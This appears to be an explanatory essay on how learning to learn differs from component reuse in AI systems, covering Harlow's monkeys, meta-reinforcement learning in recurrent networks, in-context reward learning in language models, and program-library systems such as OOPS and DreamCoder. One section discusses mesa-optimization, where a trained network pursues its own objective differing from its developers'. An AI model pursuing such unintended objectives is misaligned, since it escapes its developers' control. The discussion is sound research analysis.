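# Learning to learn and component reuse in AI systems: how each arises and how to tell them apart

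## What a system keeps, and what counts as learning to learn

*Learning to learn*, or *meta-learning*, is a change in how a system learns that lets it learn new tasks faster. In *component reuse*, the system keeps something from an earlier task that already does part of a later one, but the way it learns stays the same. Both visibly speed up later tasks. Psychologists described the effect in monkeys in the 1940s, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since at least 1987. It can also be *unintended*, meaning that it appears although the training objective didn't specify faster learning on new tasks and no designer asked for it.

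Thrun asked in the title of an early paper whether learning the n-th thing is any easier than learning the first. In his object-recognition experiments, methods that carried knowledge from task to task generalized more accurately from less training data, and he credited this to transfer. *Transfer* is the broadest of the terms here. It covers any effect of earlier tasks on the learning or performance of a later one, including a harmful effect (negative transfer), so evidence of transfer does not by itself identify the source of a gain.

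### Why the tenth task might go faster

In an invented example, a company gives an agent (a language model that plans, writes code and runs it) a series of jobs. In each job, the agent must turn one supplier's messy price list into a clean table. The jobs form a *task family*, meaning that they share a structure but differ in the details. After each job, the agent saves scripts and notes to a folder. The first job takes 30 attempts and the tenth takes six, though nobody retrains the model in between.

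The folder is a *library*, a store outside the model's weights from which the system can retrieve what it saved. A *component* is anything the system learned on one task and kept for later ones. In this agent the components are *skills*, written as code or as instructions; in other systems they are network modules, programs, or features that a neural network has learned to detect. If the agent wrote a date parser on job three and the tenth list needs one, the agent can use the stored parser, and the gain comes from component reuse.

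Or perhaps the parser was in the folder all along, but on earlier jobs the agent opened the wrong scripts first, and now it goes straight to the right one and chains it with two others. In this case, the system chooses and combines its components better. If that is only because the folder has grown, so that any given pick is more likely to be useful, the cause is still the components. If the agent now searches the folder differently, its *learning procedure* has changed. That term covers whatever turns experience on a new task into better performance, including how the system finds, chooses and revises components.

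The learning procedure can change in ways that have little to do with the folder. For example, the agent might start testing each fix on five rows and reading the error message before it runs the whole file. It would then learn faster from its mistakes, even on a list where no saved script helped.

Two more explanations involve no better problem-solving at all. One is *interface learning*, where the system picks up the required output format or the right tool calls. Suppose the checking program rejected 20 of the first 30 attempts only because the prices carried a currency sign. That leaves ten real attempts on the first job against six on the tenth, and most of the improvement has gone. The other is compute. If the agent thinks for four times as long per attempt on later jobs, it needs fewer attempts, but nothing it learned is responsible. (The tenth list may also just be easier.)

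Within each job, the agent also reads error messages and does better on the next attempt, while its weights stay fixed. This is *in-context learning*, improvement that comes from examples or feedback in the model's input. It is easy to confuse with *task recognition*, where the system identifies which known task it has been given. An agent that spots the same supplier's layout from job four and reruns the old solution has recognized a task but learned nothing new.

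Some self-improving systems have a *task agent*, which does the job, and a *meta agent*, which rewrites the system. The meta agent adds a component when it puts a new script in the system's script folder, but it changes the learning procedure when it rewrites the code that searches that folder.

### A weak criterion and a strict one

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as learning to learn, but they start from a shared idea of ordinary learning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) adopts Mitchell's 1997 definition, which says that for a given task, training experience and performance measure, an algorithm learns if its performance at the task improves with experience. This definition covers one task at a time. According to Vilalta and Drissi, an ordinary learner of this kind extracts no knowledge across tasks, so if it is run again on the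 same data, it produces the same hypothesis, however well or badly the last one did.

The weak criterion extends Mitchell's idea to many tasks. It goes back to Thrun and Pratt (1998), in *Learning to Learn*, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) restates it as the effect that an agent, on average, improves at each new task faster than it did at earlier ones. For systems that learn from rewards, Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, compares learning to velocity, the rise in reward over time, and meta-learning to acceleration, the rise in that velocity. An outsider can check for acceleration without examining the system's internals. The drawback is that all the explanations for the price-list agent could meet the criterion, including the currency sign.

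Under the strict criterion, the learning procedure itself must change. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, complains that people sometimes confuse metalearning with simple transfer learning. He gives the example of an ordinary feedforward network that learns new images faster after pre-training on other images, even though its learning algorithm has not changed. An anonymous reviewer for the 2016 NIPS conference similarly complained that Thrun and Pratt's introduction was "muddling the waters", arguing that meta-learning is about learning the learning algorithm itself.

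Schmidhuber's definition of "true" metalearning was stricter in 2020 than in 2017. In the 2020 version, it starts from a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, with instructions that can modify the code in any computable way, inside a framework that keeps only the useful modifications. In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms* (2017), he had called that arrangement "radical" and required the "true" kind only to be more than transfer and more than the tuning of a few settings. He does not apply the stricter definition throughout the 2020 page, which also counts as metalearning a 2001 project by his former student Hochreiter, in which plain gradient descent trained recurrent networks to learn new functions quickly.

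Schaul and Schmidhuber's 2010 definition, which Binz and colleagues quote, is more workable. Under this definition, a meta-learning algorithm uses its experience to change some or all of a learning algorithm, so that the modified learner is better than the original at learning from further experience. The strict criterion used below is close to this, but it also requires the change to speed up the learning of new tasks by more than the stored components alone would. Otherwise, a system would count as a better learner just because it had stored more components.

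### Components C and procedure P

A little notation shows why the condition is hard to check. Hold the task, the interface and the compute constant, and write the system's performance as

F(C, P)

where C is the stock of stored components and P is the learning procedure. Before the first job the system has C₁ and P₁. By the tenth it has C₁₀ and P₁₀. Suppose that, given five attempts, the agent gets 40 percent of the rows right in its early state and 70 percent in its late state. At least three different stories fit those two numbers (all the figures are invented):

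| Story | F(C₁, P₁) | F(C₁₀, P₁) | F(C₁, P₁₀) | F(C₁₀, P₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The components did it | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| The procedure did it | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Each needs the other | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

Watching the agent work shows only the outer two columns, which are identical in every row. Recording more jobs does not help, because C and P change together with each one. To fill in the middle columns, an experimenter has to freeze or swap either C or P, creating hybrids such as the old procedure with the new library.

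The bottom row deserves attention because it is quite plausible. A better way of searching the folder is worth nothing when the folder is empty, and a full folder is worth little to an agent that cannot find anything in it. The total gain of 30 points splits as follows if the components change first:

[F(C₁₀, P₁) − F(C₁, P₁)] + [F(C₁₀, P₁₀) − F(C₁₀, P₁)] = 0 + 30

Changing the components first and then the procedure credits the whole gain to the procedure, while reversing the order credits it all to the components. In such a case, there is no single answer to how much of the gain is learning to learn, and an accurate report would say that the two work only in combination.

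The field's usual notation does not separate P from C. *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022) writes the trained model as φ = φᵗʳ(D | θ), where D is the data for the new task and θ is whatever the tasks share. Meta-learning then means choosing θ so that the models trained with it do well on their respective tasks. But θ can be a learning rate, which belongs in P, or a shared feature extractor, which belongs in C. Either can reduce error on new tasks, so the reduction alone does not show which one produced it.

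### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow published the first well-known demonstration of learning to learn, *The Formation of Learning Sets*, in 1949. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects on a tray, one of which had food under it. The food stayed with the same object throughout the problem, while the objects swapped sides unpredictably. Each new problem used a new pair of objects. Eight monkeys worked through 344 problems, most of them only a few trials long. Their second-trial choices were little better than chance on the early problems, but were correct well over 90 percent of the time by the end.

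Each problem in this design contains its own control. On the first trial with two unfamiliar objects, the monkey can only guess. If the animals had carried over answers from old problems, and those answers had fitted, they would have done better on that first trial. They improved on the second trial instead, after seeing one outcome. They had learned to use that outcome by staying with the object if there was food under it and otherwise switching. In the notation above, this is a change in P. The monkeys surely also got used to the tray and the experimenters, which is interface learning, but that would not help them choose between two new objects.

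*Learning to reinforcement learn* describes the usual meta-learning architecture as two systems, a fast one that adapts to each task and a slow one that tunes the fast one across tasks. Harlow's results fit that description well, since the fast learning happened within each problem and the slow learning happened across hundreds of them.

Harlow's monkeys meet the strict criterion because their procedure changed, even though the change was narrow. A skeptic could reasonably object that each problem has just two possible answers, so an experienced monkey may only be finding out which of two familiar situations it is in, which is closer to task recognition than to learning something new. The new procedure, stay-or-switch, also works for little beyond two objects and a constant reward. Kirsch draws the same distinction among machines, between learners that are very fast on tasks resembling their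 training and general-purpose learners that also work on quite different problems.

### Modular meta-learning, a boundary case

Unlike Harlow's monkeys, which could not reuse their old answers, the system in *Modular meta-learning* (Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) works almost entirely by reuse. Its components are modules, which are small neural networks with their own weights. In one experiment, each task was the sum of two functions from a set of 16 common ones, such as square, sine and absolute value, which gives 256 possible pairs. The researchers trained the system on 230 of these tasks and tested it on a different one. The system had 20 modules and had to fit each task with the sum of two.

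Training alternates between simulated annealing, a random search over which modules each task uses, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of the modules in use. The search proposes a different module for some task and accepts the swap if the error falls. Occasionally it accepts a swap that raises the error, to avoid getting stuck. When a new task arrives, the weights stay fixed and only the search runs, looking for the two modules whose sum best fits a handful of examples.

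Alet and colleagues compared this algorithm, BounceGrad, with MAML and with a single network trained on pooled data from all the tasks. MAML is a standard meta-learning method that finds starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent can adapt a network to a new task. The figures below are errors, scaled so that always guessing the average would score about 100.

| Tasks | Pooled network | MAML | BounceGrad |
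|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of functions, 16 examples | 31.9 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Sine waves of varying frequency and phase | 98.1 | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Robot pushing, familiar objects | 21.5 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Robot pushing, new objects | 18.4 | 16.9 | 17.1 |

BounceGrad nearly eliminated the error on the sums because its modules had together come to match all 16 original functions, although the system never saw any of those functions alone. MAML did better on the sine waves, where success depends on exact numerical values that no fixed module is likely to hold. The robot data show a weaker version of the same pattern, with an advantage when the object had appeared in training and almost none when it had not. These results are roughly what one would expect if the gains came from stored parts that fit the task. However, Alet and colleagues did not set out to test that explanation, and the robot differences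 are small.

This counts as learning to learn under the weak criterion. It is hard to see how it could under the strict one, since a programmer wrote the search and it runs the same way on every new task. Only C improved, not P. The researchers call the problem "a form of transfer learning, sometimes also called meta-learning".

There is also a case for calling this learning to learn. Training selected modules for how well the system performed *after* the search had arranged them, not for how accurate each module was by itself, so the objective was about learning new tasks. A stock of 20 well-chosen modules also narrows the range of hypotheses that the search has to consider, which changes what the system can learn from four data points. A follow-up paper, *Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (Alet, Weng and colleagues, 2023), writes the learning algorithm as A(D,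 Θ), with the module weights Θ as its parameters, so new modules make a new algorithm by definition. This is consistent, but it counts every reuse of a component as learning to learn, which removes the distinction between the two. It seems better to say that the training objective was learning to learn and that training produced a set of reusable components.

The follow-up also shows what would count as learning to learn. The task is to predict how a set of interacting objects, such as charged particles, will move. The system uses one module for each pair of objects, so the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly as objects are added. The researchers therefore trained another network on the results of earlier searches, which uses the data from a new task to propose likely arrangements. The module weights still stay constant on a new task, but past tasks have changed the search, so P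 has changed along with C. The system handled 50,000 datasets, compared with a few hundred for its predecessor. The learned search does not account for all of that increase, because the researchers had also found a way to process many tasks in parallel.

### When everything sits in one set of weights

With BounceGrad, an observer can at least point to C, which is a list of modules. A single trained network offers nothing of the kind, and an example from Binz and colleagues helps to show why. A biologist finds a new insect species and wants to predict how long its members are. Across known species the mean length averages 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their own species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The first specimen measures 16 cm. Bayes' rule weighs that specimen against the 10 cm expectation, each in proportion to its precision (one over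 the variance), and so predicts for the next one:

(10/9 + 16/4) / (1/9 + 1/4) ≈ 14.2 cm

After two more specimens, of 12 and 15 cm, the prediction becomes about 13.8 cm. On paper, the parts are easy to separate. The 10 and the 3 are knowledge kept from other species, so they belong in C, and the weighing rule is P.

Binz and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to make the same predictions, using simulated species as its tasks. Before training, the network is not strictly a learning algorithm, because seeing more specimens does not improve its guesses. After training, its predictions closely resemble those of Bayes' rule, and it adapts to each new species without changing its weights. But the same weights hold both the expectation of 10 cm and the rule for weighing evidence against it, so nobody can delete one and keep the other, as they could if one were stored in a separate folder.

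The same difficulty affects how researchers classify whole methods. Binz and colleagues say it is often not trivial to separate meta-learning from normal learning, and they list starting weights among the things a system can meta-learn, along with learning rates and entire learning algorithms. MAML learns starting weights, which could in principle encode a new way of learning. But Kirsch, citing Raghu and others, writes that in practice such methods rely mostly on reusing features. Most of the gains from a method with meta-learning in its name may therefore come from stored components, and measuring its error on new tasks would not show this.

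An agent with a separate library is easier to analyze, mainly because much of it stays fixed. The language model behind the price-list agent mixes a great deal of knowledge with some ways of learning. But if nobody retrains the model between the first job and the tenth, its weights are the same for both and cannot explain the difference. The change is in the folder or in the code that searches it.

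The folder can hold pieces of P as well as pieces of C. For example, a saved note might read, "When a price fails to parse, print five failing rows before editing anything." The agent stores this note the same way it stores the date parser, but the note supplies no part of any answer. It changes what the agent does with an error, so it works as a piece of P. Sorting the contents of a library therefore means looking at what each item does, which is tedious but feasible as long as the items are readable. If the company also fine-tunes the model on transcripts of its past jobs, some of the change is in the weights, where nobody can read it item by item.

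## How a network trained on many tasks can acquire a second learning procedure

Training a network with some memory on a long series of related tasks can give it a second learning procedure, even if it has no external storage. This procedure runs in the network's activity and keeps working after researchers freeze the weights. Nobody programs it, and the training objective need not include learning speed, so this is one way learning to learn can arise unintentionally.

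A well-known demonstration comes from the neuroscience paper *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to work as a learning system of its own. The paper supported this idea with simulations of a small artificial network, which are informative about networks whether or not the brain works that way.

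### Training on one bandit after another

A two-armed bandit is a choice between two slot machines, or arms, that pay out with different probabilities. The player does not know the probabilities and has to find the better arm by trying both. In each training episode of the simulations, the network made a series of pulls on a bandit with new probabilities.

The network was recurrent, meaning its activity at each step fed into the next, so it could carry information from one pull to another. Before each pull, it received its previous choice and the resulting reward. The researchers reset its activity at the start of every episode, so anything it kept from earlier bandits had to be in its weights.

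During training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted those weights. It made a choice more likely if the choice had led to more reward than the network predicted, and less likely if it had led to less. After many episodes, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network more bandits. It tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the arms paid 0.6 and 0.4 than when they paid 0.25 and 0.75. Wang and colleagues also measured its regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm, and found that the network learned about as efficiently as standard algorithms that people had designed for bandits.

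The training algorithm was no longer changing anything, so it cannot have produced this learning. Only the network's activity changed from one pull to the next.

### A bandit with arms that pay 0.9 and 0.1

A simpler bandit shows what the network has to do. Suppose that one arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and that each arm is equally likely to be the good one. The player pulls arm A and wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is the good arm is now

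(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The chance that A pays again is a little lower, since A could still be the bad arm:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

| Results so far | Belief that A is the good arm | Best next pull | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Either | 0.5 |
| A won | 0.9 | A | 0.82 |
| A won twice | 0.988 | A | 0.89 |
| A won, then A lost | 0.5 | Either | 0.5 |
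| A lost | 0.1 | B | 0.82 |

Each result multiplies or divides the odds by nine, and a loss on B is as good a sign for A as a win on A. The player therefore has to remember just one number, the count of results that favor A minus the count of results that favor B. The best policy is to pull whichever arm is ahead. (In this bandit, both arms are equally informative, so there is never a reason to try the one that looks worse. In most bandits there sometimes is.)

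This policy is a fixed rule for turning a history into a choice. A player who follows it can expect 0.5 on the first pull, 0.82 on the second and almost 0.9 by the tenth, while a player without memory would average 0.5 on every pull, whichever arm it preferred. The policy's performance at the task improves with experience, which is all that Mitchell's definition of learning requires. The rule is therefore a learning procedure, even though it never changes.

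Training would find such a rule because its objective is reward, and a network that learns faster collects more of it. An adjustment that makes the network favor arm A helps in half of the episodes and hurts in the other half, so these adjustments roughly cancel. An adjustment that makes it repeat a choice after a win helps whichever arm is good, so these adjustments add up. A network that, like Harlow's monkeys, stays after a win and switches after a loss averages 0.82 from the second pull onward. Keeping count brings the average close to 0.9, so training can improve the network further.

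### How the learned procedure differs from the training algorithm

The learning procedure that emerges depends on the training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on bandits whose two payoff probabilities always summed to one, it identified the better arm faster than a network trained on independent arms. It had learned that evidence against one arm is evidence for the other. In the terms of the previous section, this is partly knowledge about the task family (C) and partly a better way of using results (P), and both are stored in the same weights.

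Another task alternated between stable periods and volatile ones, in which the payoffs flipped every 25 trials. It makes sense to react more strongly to each new result when payoffs keep changing, and human players do. The network did too, with its weights frozen. The researchers estimated its learning rate, which is how far one result moves its estimate of an arm's payoff. This rate was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 they had set for the training algorithm, but the comparison is rather loose, because one rate scales changes to weights and the other scales changes to an estimated payoff. The network's rate also rose and fell with the volatility of the task, while the training algorithm's rate was fixed, and this seems to be stronger evidence of a second learning procedure.

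The difference is clearest in the two-step task. The player first chooses left or right. Each choice leads to its own usual second state 80 percent of the time and to the other choice's usual state 20 percent of the time. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose the player goes left, lands in the state that usually follows right, and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner only links actions with rewards, so it becomes more likely to go left again. A *model-based* learner also uses which state each choice usually leads to, so it goes right.

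Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, and after 10,000 episodes it behaved like a model-based learner. In one trained copy that they analyzed in detail, the errors in the network's internal reward predictions also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89), while a model-free algorithm explained almost none of the pattern. This makes it hard to argue that the network had simply copied its training algorithm.

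They also rebuilt Harlow's experiment with images on a simulated screen, changing the pair every six trials. The successful networks eventually learned each new pair from a single trial, as the monkeys had. But only 14 of 50 networks reached the maximum performance, and the published learning curve averages only those 14.

### Three conditions, and why each is needed

According to Wang and colleagues, a network acquires a second learning procedure if it has a suitable memory, trains on a series of related tasks, and has its weights tuned by reinforcement learning.

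The memory has to hold information about recent actions and rewards. In the example above, a player who forgets the last pull, or remembers it but never finds out whether it paid, is back at 0.5 every time. The information about reward doesn't have to be an explicit reward signal. The researchers got comparable behavior when they gave the network its prediction error instead, and they suggest that the taste of juice could work equally well for an animal.

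Training is necessary because a new network has a memory but no useful way of turning past rewards into choices. This training probably doesn't have to be reinforcement learning. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network only to make predictions, and it then learned to estimate the lengths of new insect species. Any training that scores the network throughout an episode could presumably work too.

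The tasks must differ so that the network has something to find out in each one. If arm A always yielded 0.9, the network could store "pull A" in its weights and ignore the rewards. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that learns only the solution when it trains on a single maze, but learns a strategy for exploring new mazes when it trains on many. The mazes must also have something in common, or no strategy would carry over.

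Calling the three conditions "sufficient" still looks too strong, given how many networks fell short on Harlow's task. A control experiment in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) adds to this doubt. Miconi used simulated evolution to train a recurrent network of 70 neurons on 14 simple memory tasks. The network's connections could also change after every trial. When Miconi disabled those changes, leaving the network with only fixed weights and its own activity, it failed on both the training tasks and a new one. Miconi attributes this to the small network and the large number of tasks. Because evolution did the training, the experiment does not test the three conditions exactly, but it suggests that a network can have memory, feedback and related tasks without acquiring a second learning procedure.

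### When the training is nominally on one task

Despite the condition about related tasks, a system can acquire a second learning procedure even when its developers trained it on only one task, for reasons Ortega and colleagues explain.

Their general account starts with prediction. Suppose that a network has to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and that each training sequence uses a different coin. The network never sees the bias, only the tosses. To predict well on average, it has to weigh the possible biases by how well they fit the tosses so far, which is what Bayes' rule does. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the ideal probability of heads is

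(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After three heads and one tail, the predicted chance of heads is 4/6, or about 67 percent. Only the two counts matter, so heads-then-tails should leave the network in the same state as tails-then-heads. The researchers trained a network of 20 units on sequences of ten tosses and then plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the ideal diagram, and different orders of the same tosses led to roughly the same place. The network is guaranteed to reach this ideal only if it can represent the best solution and training finds it. It may also go wrong on sequences longer than those in training.

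The argument about a single task applies this account to one endless stream of data. Let z be the hidden state of whatever generates the stream, x what the network observes, and m the state of the network's memory:

xₜ = h(zₜ)
zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ)
mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, mₜ)

If the memory has finitely many states, at least one of them, m\*, must come up again and again in an endless stream. Cutting the stream wherever the memory is in state m\* produces pieces that each start with the network in the same condition, as if it had been reset. But the generator may be in a different state at the start of each piece, and the network has to infer that state from the data that follow. The hidden state plays the same role as the bias of the coin or the identity of the good arm. An algorithm that updates the network on a long enough stretch of the stream is therefore training it on a batch of different tasks, although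 its developers set up only one.

A hypothetical network predicts the next word in a single endless log of help-desk messages. It nominally has one task, but each conversation brings an unknown customer with an unknown problem. A network that can work these out from the first few lines will predict the rest better.

The argument requires that the network's memory does not always determine the generator's exact state. If it did, the generator would be in the same state every time the memory returned to m\*, and every piece would be the same task. This is why Ortega and colleagues specify that the network's capacity is bounded. They offer the argument without an experiment, and it shows only that the training data can have the right structure, not that a network will learn anything useful from it. They also warn that developers cannot easily control what a network learns this way, and they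 connect this to the open problem of undesirable emergent properties in AI safety.

### The dispute over mesa-optimization

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree on what these results show about *mesa-optimization*. Training is an optimization process that searches for weights that score well on an objective. In mesa-optimization, the trained network is itself an optimizer and pursues an objective while it runs. That objective could differ from the one the developers used in training.

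Some researchers saw the bandit network as an early example, or at least a warning, because one learning algorithm had produced another that nobody specified, under conditions that many AI systems meet.

Critics replied that basic theory predicts all of this. If the better arm is hidden, the best policy has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. On this view, a network that responds to its recent wins is no more surprising than a Pong-playing network that moves its paddle according to where the ball is. People call the first behavior "learning" mainly because computer scientists have long studied bandits as a learning problem.

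The critics also objected to inferring mechanism from behavior. By "optimizer", many people in this debate mean a system that searches, generating possible actions and scoring them against a goal. Playing a bandit well is almost no evidence of such a search, because a player can do it without considering alternatives in any interesting sense. The ideal player in the 0.9 and 0.1 example keeps a single count, and a cruder player could usually pick whichever arm had paid best over the last ten trials.

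Defenders can accept most of this, but a predictable result may still be one that the developers did not intend or do not understand. Someone who trains a network for reward may get a system with its own learning rate and exploration habits, and freezing the weights will not stop it from learning. This is also to be expected because the training algorithm can respond to an action only after the network has taken it. If acting well requires working something out first, the network has to do that itself. Defenders add that the networks do more than repeat whatever action was last rewarded, and the two-step and volatility results support this.

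Much of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between a good model of the data and a learning procedure. A network that forecasts the weather, for example, may have learned in training that rain tends to follow rain, so that one rainy day improves its forecast for the next. Few people would call that learning to learn. But if the patterns drift, with rain coming in pairs for one month and on alternate days the next, the network needs a more general way of detecting patterns, and there is no obvious point at which it changes from a forecaster into a learner. Miconi removes the boundary by defining any task that depends on memory as a learning-to-learn task. This is consistent, but it means that any network that solves a memory task has automatically learned to learn, which is close to what the critics were complaining about.

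The critics seem right that these experiments provide very little evidence about search. But a network can learn to learn without search. The test that separates learning to learn from component reuse is whether training changed how the network uses experience to improve its performance. Training did change this in the bandit network, even if the new procedure is little more than careful counting. A player who knows that one arm has a reward rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1 only has to recognize which of two known tasks it faces. Whether a network can do more than this seems to depend partly on how varied its training tasks were. Identifying the procedure a network has learned requires looking inside it, as researchers have done with transformers that appear to carry out a form of gradient descent.

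### Large language models and rewards in the prompt

Most large language models are transformers, which meet the memory condition differently from recurrent networks. A transformer has access to its whole input at every step, so it can recompute what a recurrent network would have to carry forward in its activity. Ordinary text also has the structure that Ortega and colleagues describe, since each document has a topic, a style and a purpose that the model must infer as it goes. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that these models have acquired learning procedures that nobody designed.

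Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) claim in *Reward Is Enough* that language models have acquired a second learning procedure, and that reinforcement learning emerges while the models run. A model attempts a task, receives a number as its reward, and tries again with all its earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. Its responses improved as this record grew, even when the same model had produced the rewards. The researchers conclude that the model can optimize a reward signal without any change to its weights.

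But a rising curve does not show that the rewards caused the rise. Tampering with the rewards in the 0.9 and 0.1 bandit would test this. Secretly swapping wins and losses would lead a player who learns from rewards to favor the wrong arm and average 0.18 on the second pull instead of 0.82. Removing the rewards would keep the player at 0.5. Wang and colleagues saw similar behavior in a related test. With their networks' weights frozen, they artificially lowered or raised the prediction error that a network received after using one lever, and its preference for that lever fell or rose accordingly.

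In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six language models raw records of past attempts with their rewards and tested the models on four benchmarks. Flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards barely changed how much the models improved, even when the prompt told the model to explore or to reason about its rewards. The improvement came from the records of past attempts, but shuffled or corrupted records worked as well as real ones. This would be consistent with interface learning, since even a scrambled attempt can show a model what an answer should look like. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the process is better understood as ordinary in-context learning than as reinforcement learning.

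This weakens the case that the kind of improvement Song and colleagues report is learning from reward. If the rewards hardly matter, it is also less surprising that a model can improve with rewards it made up itself. Large models may still be able to learn from rewards in their input. The bandit network could raise its score in training only by using its rewards, whereas a model that learned mainly from predicting text may have gained little in training from using a number printed next to an answer. Agents trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, with feedback along the way, come closer to meeting the three conditions, so they are more likely to have learned a procedure that does respond to reward.

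Any procedure that the price-list agent's model acquired in its developer's training was already there on the first job. It could therefore explain progress within each job but not, by itself, the drop from 30 attempts to six. But if the agent pastes transcripts of old jobs into its prompt, the same procedure has more information to use, and later jobs may go faster even though the procedure has not changed.

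## How stored programs and skills can change the search for later ones

A library of stored programs can change how a system learns even if the model's weights stay fixed. The system can run a stored program again, which is component reuse. A stored program can also influence the search for new programs by making some candidates more likely than others. An experiment from 2002 shows this with programs of about ten instructions, which are short enough to follow in full.

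### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

The experiment comes from Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which describes a system (OOPS for short) that solves a series of tasks by searching for programs. It builds on Leonid Levin's universal search, which gives every possible program a probability in advance and then a matching share of the running time. If the right program has probability P and takes t steps to run, the search needs roughly

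t / P

steps to find it. Making that program 1,000 times more probable therefore makes the search about 1,000 times shorter.

Levin's search starts from scratch on every task, whereas OOPS stores each program that solves a task and freezes it so that nothing can overwrite it. On the next task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and the other half on fresh ones. A fresh program can call a frozen program, or copy it and edit the copy.

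A program can also change the probabilities of its own next instructions. OOPS runs each program while still writing it, adding an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code, so the start of a program can redirect the search for the rest. An earlier system from Schmidhuber's group also raised the probability of successful programs, but it used a fixed rule that experience could not improve. In OOPS, the search can discover ways of changing the probabilities.

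### Sixty tasks and one useful hint

Schmidhuber gave OOPS two sets of 30 tasks. In the first set, it had to write n ones followed by n twos, for every n up to 30. The second set was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program (one that calls itself) can generate the moves for any number of disks.

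Without the first task set, OOPS could not get beyond three disks of the puzzle in a week on a personal computer. With the first set included, it finished the whole series in about four days.

| Solved so far | Total search and running steps | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | 480,000 | Fresh program |
| Ones and twos, up to n = 5 | 3 billion | Extensions of the first program |
| Ones and twos, up to n = 6 | 30.7 billion | Fresh recursive program |
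| Ones and twos, up to n = 30 | About 20,000 more | Same program again |
| Hanoi, up to 2 disks | 260 billion | Fresh program |
| Hanoi, up to 3 disks | 541 billion | Fresh recursive program |
| Hanoi, up to 30 disks | 679 billion | Same program again |

The recursive program for the ones and twos works for any n, but the five earlier tasks did not help OOPS find it. OOPS had been lengthening a clumsy program that only worked up to n = 5, and at n = 6 starting again took less search time. The remaining 24 tasks then took about 20 milliseconds through component reuse alone.

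The general Hanoi program benefited from the earlier ones-and-twos program. Its first three instructions raise the probability of every instruction in that program. These include the instructions for starting a procedure, making it call itself and ending it, all of which the Hanoi program needs. Its other seven instructions then become much easier to find. The Hanoi program never calls the ones-and-twos program, which would not help it move disks.

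Schmidhuber worked out how much easier. He had set the starting probabilities so that six favored instructions had a probability of 74/511 each and the rest 1/511. The opening needs three favored instructions. Once it has run, each of the remaining seven has a probability of 74/876, so the whole program has probability

(74/511)³ × (74/876)⁷ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹

Without the opening, only three of those seven would be favored instructions:

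(74/511)³ × (1/511)⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴

The longer program has three more instructions but is about 2,000 times more probable. Schmidhuber estimates the speed-up at "a factor of 1000 or so", enough to cut several years to a few days.

He calculated that factor from the probabilities because measuring it would have taken years of running the slower search. The failed week-long attempt is at least consistent with it. He also helped the system considerably by choosing the first task set to teach it something about recursion, favoring instructions he expected to be useful, and including among them the one that raises probabilities. He calculated that a person who knew the answer could have limited the search to the seven instructions that matter, which would have given the solution a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ without any earlier tasks.

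The frozen ones-and-twos program belongs to the stored components, C. The three-instruction opening uses it to change the search, which is part of the learning procedure, P. This affects only the search for the rest of the program that starts with that opening, and the rules for dividing up time stay the same. The change also depends on both C and P, because the opening helps only if there is an old program to draw on.

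### What DreamCoder and Voyager can change

In *DreamCoder* (2021), Ellis, Wong and colleagues described a system that builds its library by rewriting its own solutions. It alternates between searching for programs that solve its current tasks and two kinds of "sleep". In one kind, it turns patterns that recur across its solutions into new library functions, keeping those that make the library and solutions shorter overall. In the other, it trains a neural network to predict from a task which functions are likely to be useful. The training examples include old tasks and new ones generated by running random programs built from the library. For example, DreamCoder learned a function for finding the n-th largest item in a list and then used it to sort lists.

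Both kinds of sleep speed up the search, but only the network clearly changes P. New functions help even when the search rule stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a library has 20 functions and a task needs a chain of six calls. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, such chains. If one new function replaces three of those calls, the solution is a chain of four calls from a library of 21. There are 21⁴, or about 194,000, of those, which is over 300 times fewer. The network changes which chains the system tries first. The researchers kept the enumeration method, the rule for compressing solutions and the training schedule fixed.

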